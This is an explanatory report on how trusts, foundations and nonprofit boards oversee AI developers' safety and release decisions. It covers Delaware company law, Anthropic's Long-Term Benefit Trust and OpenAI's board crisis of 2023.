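# Trusts, Foundations and Other Non-Shareholder Bodies That Oversee AI Developers' Safety and Release Decisions

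## Who controls a company, and what power a body without a financial stake can hold

A non-shareholder oversight body is a trust, foundation or committee that serves a stated purpose and holds formal powers over a company that do not come from a financial stake. Such bodies oversee two of the best-known AI developers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a majority of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit business, and a committee of the Foundation's board can require the company to halt a model's release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes both arrangements and asks who can refuse when profit and safety conflict.

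The case for such a body starts from externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who took no part in it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic gave externalities as its reason for setting up the Trust, and argued that AI may produce larger ones than any earlier technology. An outside body's power to address them depends mostly on ordinary company law, particularly that of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate.

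### How shareholders control a company

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. It acts by majority vote of the directors present, if enough of them attend (normally more than half of the full board). The board selects the chief executive, who hires the managers and staff.

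Shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and can sue directors who breach their duties. The holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case the shareholders normally need cause. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, which ties the directors' own money to the share price. Shareholders vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or an amendment to the charter, the founding document that sets out the company's purpose and classes of shares. They do not vote on product launches, so a shareholder who thinks an AI model is dangerous cannot vote against its release.

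These rights are also slow to use. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, only the board, or someone whom the charter or bylaws authorise, can call a special meeting of shareholders, and everyone entitled to vote must get between 10 and 60 days' notice. Written consent is faster, because the holders of enough votes can sign a document that takes effect without a meeting or advance notice. A charter can rule this out, and collecting the signatures takes a lot of work in a company with thousands of scattered shareholders. Someone who holds every share of a class can do it in an afternoon, which matters a good deal for the bodies this report covers.

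Directors owe the company and its shareholders legal duties of loyalty and care, known as fiduciary duties. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. When the company is up for sale, the duty narrows to getting the highest price reasonably available. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 as an example. He says that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

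Courts rarely second-guess an ordinary business decision by informed directors who have no personal interest in it, and the board of an ordinary company could delay a risky model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the business. A delay is harder to defend if it protects outsiders but never makes up for what it costs shareholders.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

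Directors have a duty to balance interests, but few people can enforce it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the stated benefit, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue the board for balancing interests badly. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $500 billion, listing would therefore lower the threshold from about $10 billion of stock to $2 million.

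A shareholder who clears the threshold must still overcome a safe harbour. The law treats a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, applied this test in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running short of cash and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that raised their combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The court held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price, even when control changes hands. It dismissed the claim under the safe harbour because the shareholders conceded that the directors who approved the deal were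 independent and attacked only their search for alternatives. The court did not decide whether closer review might apply to a sale outside the safe harbour.

Directors of a PBC "can and must balance" the interests, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). The law leaves the result to them. The same wording gives strong protection to a board that holds back a profitable model for the public's sake and to a board that considers the danger and releases the model anyway. Investors who wanted more money brought *Drakes Landing*, so it offers little guidance on a suit by shareholders who think the board cared too little about the public. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be, and describes the case law on their directors' duties as scarce.

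A PBC faces a little pressure from disclosure because it must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit. However, the board chooses the objectives and the measures, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic itself considered the PBC form insufficient. The company wrote in 2023 that the form legally allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone except shareholders.

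### Purpose trusts and nonprofit parents

One way to supply the missing accountability is to let someone with no financial stake choose the directors. AI developers have used two legal forms to do this.

Anthropic chose a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people, the beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its property can be a single share, which can carry control of the board without any claim on profits. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a company create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, and a charter can give one class the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust's Class T share has no economic rights and no vote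 on general shareholder matters. The trustees are legally stockholders, but unlike other stockholders they do not profit when the share price rises.

A trust with no beneficiaries needs someone else to hold its trustees to its purpose. In Delaware, this is an "enforcer", whom the trust document names or, failing that, the Court of Chancery appoints. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, a person with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint an enforcer unless the trust document provides otherwise, and the document may reserve the right of enforcement to a single person. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, finds that Anthropic's Trust can be enforced by the trustees, the company and a company that the founders own. Outside shareholders can enforce it only if they have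 held 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year and keep that holding throughout the lawsuit. Enforcement therefore rests largely with the people the Trust oversees and with very large investors.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with no shareholders, controls OpenAI's for-profit company through its right to appoint the whole board. It also owns 26% of the company, but an ordinary shareholder with that stake could not expect to choose every director. If a charitable nonprofit strays from its purpose, the state attorney general can take it to court. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring also came with a written agreement with California's attorney general. The nonprofit's mission therefore has a public authority behind it, unlike a purpose trust's, though an attorney general has many other cases and can choose not to pursue this one.

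### Five powers

Under either legal form, what the outside body can do about a particular model depends on the powers that the charter, a contract or a company policy gives it, and on how those powers fit into the company's release process. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on how it judges severe risks and which safeguards it uses to make harm less likely, such as filters that block help with weapons, limits on who may use a model, and security against theft. A risk determination is the formal finding on how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards suffice. Management makes that finding at both companies. At Anthropic it falls to the chief executive and a senior safety officer, and at OpenAI to the chief executive or a delegate, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group.

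The weakest power an outside body can have is the right to be informed. It may cover advance notice of certain decisions, access to documents, or both. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes a broad right to request information. The company can refuse a request to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

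A right to advise adds a hearing. The body gives its opinion, and the board or chief executive remains free to decide otherwise.

When a body has the right to approve or refuse a decision, the company needs its agreement before acting. Delaware law allows this because a company's charter may give some of the board's powers to other people. A company can also write an approval right into its safety framework, as Anthropic has for certain risk findings, but such a policy is usually easier to change than a charter.

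A body that can appoint and remove directors has indirect influence over every decision the board makes, including who is chief executive. It can choose directors who share its concerns and replace those who disappoint it, but it cannot tell them how to vote. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and must use their own judgment regardless of who appointed them.

A body that can halt a release directly doesn't have to act through an intermediary. OpenAI's committee has this power, and can use it even on a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The ranking here is based on how much force each power has in a dispute over a single release. If the powers were ranked by breadth, the power to appoint directors would come first.

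The table compares these powers with what other people around a company can do. An independent director has no job at the company and no significant business tie to it.

| Power | Ordinary shareholder | Independent director | Advisory panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be informed | Can inspect minutes and board papers for a proper purpose, and go to court after five business days without access | Can examine any records reasonably related to the role | Sees what management shares |
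| Advise | Can write to the board, which need not reply | Argues the case before the vote | Makes recommendations |
| Approve or refuse | Votes on mergers and charter changes, not on releases | Has one vote and cannot block alone | No power |
| Appoint and remove directors | Votes in proportion to shares | Helps fill some vacancies | No power |
| Halt a release | No power | Needs a majority of the board | No power |

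### An invented case

An imaginary developer has seven directors. An outside body elected four of them, and the ordinary shareholders elected three. The board votes 5 to 2 to release a new model in nine days. The outside body elected both of the directors who voted no. In its risk determination, management found the safeguards adequate. The members of the outside body have heard that testers got past the filter meant to block help with biological weapons, and they think the release is unsafe.

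If the body has only a right to information, it can ask for the test results that day and might have them by Tuesday. An ordinary shareholder would have to send a sworn demand stating a proper purpose, wait five business days, and then ask a court for help with two days left before the release. The body would probably also learn more than the shareholder, but it has no other power it could use to stop the model's release on Wednesday.

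A body with a right to advise can send the board a memo the same evening. To change the outcome, the memo would have to persuade two of the five directors in the majority. It carries some legal weight, because the safe harbour protects only informed decisions and a shareholder may later get to read the documents the directors had. Prudent directors would want an answer to the memo before Wednesday. But the law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own staff, so if management answers that it has fixed the filter, the board can accept that and proceed.

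A right of approval means the company has to persuade the body, because a release cannot lawfully go ahead without the body's consent. Disputes are then likely to be about what the right covers. If it applies to a "general release", the company might offer the model to a few hundred selected customers and argue that it doesn't need consent. If the right sits in a company policy, the board might amend the policy. And if management releases the model regardless, the body needs legal standing to go to court, and a court that acts within days.

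If the charter permits, the body can remove the two of its directors who voted yes by signing a written consent on Monday night. That alone does not stop the release, because the remaining five directors would still favour it by 3 to 2. The body also has to fill the two seats with people who are willing to join a board during a crisis and who come to share its view. If it has candidates ready, the new board can meet within days and reverse the decision by 4 to 3. If it has to start a search, it will not find them by Wednesday. The replacements also need time to read the evidence, since a vote on their first morning would hardly be informed. Meanwhile, any shareholder or director could ask the Court of Chancery to rule on whether the removals were valid, which would leave the make-up of the board in doubt during the days that matter. The reversal also requires all four of the body's directors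 to agree, because a single defection would give the release a 4 to 3 majority.

If the body has a direct power to halt a launch, it sends an instruction on Monday night and the company must stop its preparations. No director has to change sides. The body still depends on the weaker rights, because without the test results it would not have known that there was anything to stop. It also has to hold its position while the company misses its revenue target and pays for computers it had reserved for the launch. Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any release, so that they know whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis.

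## First attempts at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2014 to 2023

### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of its AI. The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Three years later, The Guardian reported that senior people at DeepMind had confirmed the board's existence but refused to say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever formally met. Outsiders could not tell whether the board had any power over Google's use of the technology.

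DeepMind was more open about its health business, which made Streams, an app for nurses and doctors in several British hospitals. It invited nine outsiders to serve as Independent Reviewers. One of the nine, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, describes the job as giving advice and drawing public attention to concerns and failings. The right to go public gave the reviewers more power than an ordinary advisory panel, but they could not veto anything. In 2018 DeepMind's founders announced that Google would take over Streams. MIT Technology Review pointed out that DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company.

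The founders also wanted a new legal structure for the whole laboratory. According to Analytics India Magazine, they argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology and that DeepMind should have the same legal form as a nonprofit. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that they also proposed a partial spinout, in which the parent turns a division into a separate business and keeps only some of the shares.

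Google objected on financial grounds. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind, which still made no profit and relied on Google for money. Under a nonprofit structure, Google might have kept paying for the research while losing control over the results. After years of negotiation, DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

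By then the founders had little to bargain with. They had obtained the promise of an ethics board in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell. After the sale Google owned the laboratory and paid its bills, so any independence depended on Google's consent.

### Google's external advisory council and the position now

During those talks, Google tried a much weaker form of outside oversight for its own AI work. On 26 March 2019, Walker (2019), Google's head of global affairs, announced a council of eight outsiders in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The members included a privacy researcher, a mathematician, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases such as facial recognition. Google planned to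 publish a report on the discussions but did not commit to following the council's advice.

Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for James's removal because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it and said it "can't function as we wanted". Time attributed the collapse to the outcry over the council's membership. The episode showed that employees could quickly bring down such a body without formal power over it, but not whether Google would have listened to the council, because no dispute over a product had arisen.

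In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research group to form Google DeepMind. Oversight of the combined laboratory is internal. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, company councils such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review the response plan when a model reaches a capability level that calls for one. Outside testers examine some models, but Google decides what to do about their findings. Google has not disclosed any trust, foundation or outside committee with the right to choose Google DeepMind's leaders or refuse a release. The laboratory's management answers to Google's executives and to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose shareholders elect the directors.

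### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, the kind of legal form that DeepMind's founders wanted. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever helped launch it in December 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to outperform humans, benefits all humanity. Musk sat on the board and pledged $1 billion in donations, as OpenAI (2025) recounted in a court filing after he sued.

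A nonprofit cannot sell shares to investors, and OpenAI's founders came to doubt that donations would cover the cost of the research. In 2017 they discussed adding a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, the talks with Musk broke down that September because the others would not give him absolute control. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Altman's later testimony that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to a controlling stake after his death, and that Musk replied that control might pass to his children. Altman said that OpenAI was started partly to keep AGI out of any one person's control. Musk left in 2018.

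The following year OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the new company, and its directors had a duty to put the mission before investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion but had no vote on who the directors were. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so the directors chose their own successors.

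This gave the directors more freedom than most company boards have, but they had no separate body to turn to if they came into conflict with the chief executive, who was also a director. Anthropic's Trust stands outside the company board, whereas at OpenAI the same few people were both the oversight body and the company's highest authority.

They also relied on that chief executive for much of what they knew. An early complaint about this came from some members of the OpenAI team under Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. After the 2019 deal, they thought Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them. This account comes from *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, which draws on more than 300 interviews. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business magazine, retells part of the book.

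### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models before release. The two companies ran it themselves, so it was not a non-shareholder body. But releases needed its approval, and OpenAI's directors could use its decisions to check whether management was following the company's safety process.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting on Altman's dismissal, describes two occasions when he gave OpenAI's directors inaccurate or incomplete information. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then preparing. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

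The India test shows a weakness in approval rights. Microsoft went ahead without the committee's consent, which was supposed to come first. The directors could have demanded an explanation or tightened the rules, but only if they knew about the test.

Mira Murati testified in 2026 that, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a later model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever had made a similar complaint about GPT-4 Turbo in a 2023 memo to the directors. Questioned under oath two years later, he did not know whether that model had gone through the review, and said the information had come from Murati. The complaint is therefore serious evidence about what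 Altman told a colleague, but weaker evidence that a model escaped review.

### How the board dismissed Altman and took him back

By the autumn of 2023 the board was down to six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI as chief executive, president and chief scientist, and Brockman chaired the board. The other three, who did not work there, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

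Sutskever had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the decision to act started when Sutskever confided some of these concerns. At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, who had her own doubts about Altman. Sutskever sent the memo only to those directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions if they became known.

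Toner's own place on the board was also in dispute. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing firing him. Sutskever, however, testified that the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had at one point supported her leaving.

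The main events took less than a week. On 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call the next day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he then resigned as president.

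Murati soon began working to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

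On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman did not regain a board seat until the following March.

### The review and the former directors' account

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to find out what had happened. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but did not release the full report.

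WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. The decision did not come from worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The lawyers thought the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. They also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

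They were more critical of how the directors had acted. The old board had rushed the decision without giving important stakeholders advance notice, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. It had not expected to destabilise the company.

WilmerHale worked for a board whose membership was set by the deal that brought Altman back, and that board had reason to want the matter settled. But the former directors agree with the review on the central point. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). In testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she cited concerns about Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and the complaints of two senior managers.

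The directors' distrust of Altman was partly about safety, although they did not dismiss him because they thought a particular model was too dangerous. Some of the information they say he withheld concerned safety reviews, and a board needs reliable reports about those reviews to judge whether a model is safe.

The best-known example of the board not being informed is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Daily Journal reported Toner's testimony that the directors learned of it from social media and that she was used to the board not being told things. Slashdot's account is slightly different: Toner first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both accounts, management had not told her. She and her colleagues were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. Altman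 said he did not benefit from it.

Altman disputes the charge of dishonesty, and testified in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The trial did not settle the dispute, because the jury rejected Musk's claims as filed too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

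The new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and added committees, including one on the mission. It also elected three more directors with experience of running large organisations. Before the review ended, OpenAI had published a safety plan under which executives would decide whether a model was safe enough to release and the board could reverse their decisions, as Tong reports in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. An advisory group would send its safety reports to both the executives and the board, giving the directors a source of information besides the chief executive.

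### Did money and staff defeat the board?

A common conclusion from these events is that legal control of an AI company means little when its investors and employees object. Stokel-Walker writes that oversight mechanisms "may not be as powerful as they appear". The employees' response supports this view. The directors had every legal right they needed, but within four days more than nine in ten employees had threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a reported valuation of about $86 billion.

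Microsoft's offer gave the threat its force. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with it. A nonprofit's directors can defend that position in principle, since their duty is not to keep a business alive. But OpenAI's work would have continued at Microsoft, with many of the same people and without the nonprofit's control. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

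A former safety employee named Campbell told the jury in 2026 that she signed the letter because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought less likely to care about safety, according to a report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Her testimony is one person's account, but it means the 700 signatures don't show how many people trusted Altman or wanted to protect their shares.

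The directors' legal power also achieved more than people commonly conclude. Altman's dismissal took effect at once, and he could return only with the board's agreement, so the directors could bargain over their departure. One of the four who had voted against him kept a seat, Altman stayed off the board for more than three months, and an outside law firm examined the affair.

A rival explanation is that the directors lost because they prepared badly and explained their decision poorly. WilmerHale's criticisms support this, as does Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not checked some of the memo's claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The directors also chose an interim chief executive who soon began working to reinstate the man she had replaced. They gave employees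 only one sentence about candour to explain the removal of a popular leader.

Murati's role is the strongest evidence for this explanation. She had supplied much of the material against Altman, and the staff would look to her once he was gone. Toner testified that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. If Murati had told the staff publicly what she had told Sutskever privately, fewer of them might have signed. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back.

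Better preparation would also have carried risks. A full inquiry would have meant questioning more people, and Sutskever expected Altman to shut the discussions down if he heard of them. A detailed public explanation would probably have exposed the two senior managers who had complained. Advance notice would have given Microsoft, the largest investor, time to organise resistance. The directors could have taken some steps with less risk, such as securing a successor's firm commitment, checking the main allegations against documents and having an explanation ready for the staff on the first day.

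Both explanations fit the evidence. Microsoft's money made it possible for almost all the staff to leave together, and the board's silence gave them little reason to stay. Nobody can say whether a well-prepared board would have won, because both causes were present at once.

The crisis is also a poor guide to what would happen if an oversight body delayed a model. Dismissing a chief executive forces employees to choose between their leader and the board within days, whereas a two-month delay leaves everyone in their job and is easier to explain if testers have found a specific danger. The directors of 2023 never reached a dispute over delaying a model. They could not have objected to the launch of ChatGPT beforehand because management had not told them it was coming.

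## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, planned from the start to have an oversight body separate from the board. A first version, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", appeared in the documents for Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic meanwhile had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and searched for suitable members. It announced the resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

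### What the founders wanted from the Trust

Anthropic wanted its directors to answer to someone besides ordinary shareholders, but did not expect this to matter for most decisions. It argued that safety and commercial success usually go together, because good safety research requires building the most capable models and sales help pay for that work. It therefore expected the Trust to stay out of day-to-day business and ordinary commercial strategy.

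The founders wanted the Trust for rare decisions with very large effects on people outside the company. For example, Anthropic said the Trust could give the company's leaders reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, when they might otherwise put reaching the market first. The Trust would do this by choosing directors. The founding design gave the trustees no vote on individual models, but a later company policy gave them a role in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which periodically describe its models' dangers and safeguards.

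According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. This does not require them to put safety above everything else, and it would give little support to a trustee who wanted to shut down a profitable product over a small risk.

The Trust's purpose mirrors the public benefit stated in Anthropic's charter, the wording of which has changed. Willison (2026) compared successive versions and found that the 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both phrases are so broad that a court would struggle to find a particular release inconsistent with them, so much depends on the judgment of the people with the power to apply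 them.

### Class T stock and the phased majority

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, at the close of its third major funding round, the Series C. The charter amendment that created the stock also added a board seat for a director elected by Series C and later investors. The Trust originally held 1,000 Class T shares, which the company merged into one in September 2026 without changing the Trust's powers. The shares at first carried a very small financial claim, but by the time of the listing they had none.

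The Trust's right to elect directors grew in steps, from one of the board's five members to two and then three. The dates depended partly on how much money Anthropic raised. Under the charter, the last step would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the Trust would gain the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third in November, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises AI companies.

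Anthropic gave two reasons for the gradual start. Nobody had tried the structure before, and the company wanted to be able to correct mistakes before the Trust held much power. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effect on society grows.

Class T stock also gives the Trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. From July 2024, for example, the charter required five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as another example.

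Notice does not give the trustees a veto, but five days could be enough time for them to act. They can press the directors for an explanation, and because the Trust holds all the Class T stock, they can replace the directors it elected without calling a shareholders' meeting. However, a series of smaller share sales could shift control without reaching the 50% threshold. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but said it did not know how much trouble that would cause the company.

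### How the trustees hold office

The Trust has seats for five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit did and as many hospital boards do. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before making a choice, but do not need their agreement.

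Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues explain that short terms make trustees re-evaluate one another often. The Trust can easily drop a member who stops attending. A trustee who takes an unpopular position also faces a vote within months, but only fellow trustees vote, and the company cannot end a trustee's term by itself under this procedure.

Trustees may not hold a financial stake in Anthropic, so they do not lose money if delaying a product lowers the share price. A trustee could still hope for a job at the company, and this gap in the rule became relevant in 2026.

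### How shareholders could change the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to repair it. It also wanted to stop anyone from dismantling the Trust just when it was most needed. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees might have been negotiating with directors they had chosen themselves.
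- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe".

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajority had to be. AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and published the figures. Shareholders could meet the requirement either by winning separate votes among three groups or by reaching a higher percentage of all votes combined. The required percentages rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority. In the table, preferred stock is the kind that investors usually buy in private funding rounds, and Series A was Anthropic's first major round.

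| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Alternative to the separate votes: all voting power except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

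The change gave small groups of founders much more power to protect the Trust. If the seven founders had held equal numbers of voting shares, any four could have given the founders' approval before November 2025. Afterwards, approval would have required six, so any two could have blocked it. The alternative route did not require the founders' separate approval, but any shareholders who together held more than 15% of the votes could block it.

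To change the Trust's rights in the charter, shareholders also needed the support of at least 75% of the directors, or four votes on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its own choices would have had to agree, and the trustees could have replaced them before they voted. This made it very hard for shareholders to weaken the rights of the Class T stock through the charter alone.

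### What only the unpublished agreements could show

The charter did not fully match Anthropic's description of the failsafe. Anthropic had described changes that could be made without the trustees' consent, but the charter also required votes from directors whom the trustees could choose and remove. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic was describing a separate document, the trust agreement. Similarly, loops concluded that any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement. The September 2026 charter gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust, and even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent.

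That agreement sets the Trust's rules, including who may enforce the Trust's purpose and how those rules can change. It could make the charter's protections much less effective. For example, if shareholders could amend it to let Anthropic's board appoint the trustees, the Class T share would keep all its rights, but the people using them would answer to the board they were supposed to oversee.

Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the documents, wrote that the trust agreement, the charter and the key contracts all used the same amendment procedures. If so, the rise to 85% probably applied to the trust agreement too. Outsiders could not check this while the agreement was private.

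There was also a voting agreement, and loops infers that the Trust had signed it, because the charter exempts "the entry into the Voting Agreement" from the rules on transferring Class T stock. Shareholders often use such contracts to promise to vote for certain candidates. The charter does not show whether this one obliged the Trust to elect particular people or had no effect on its choices.

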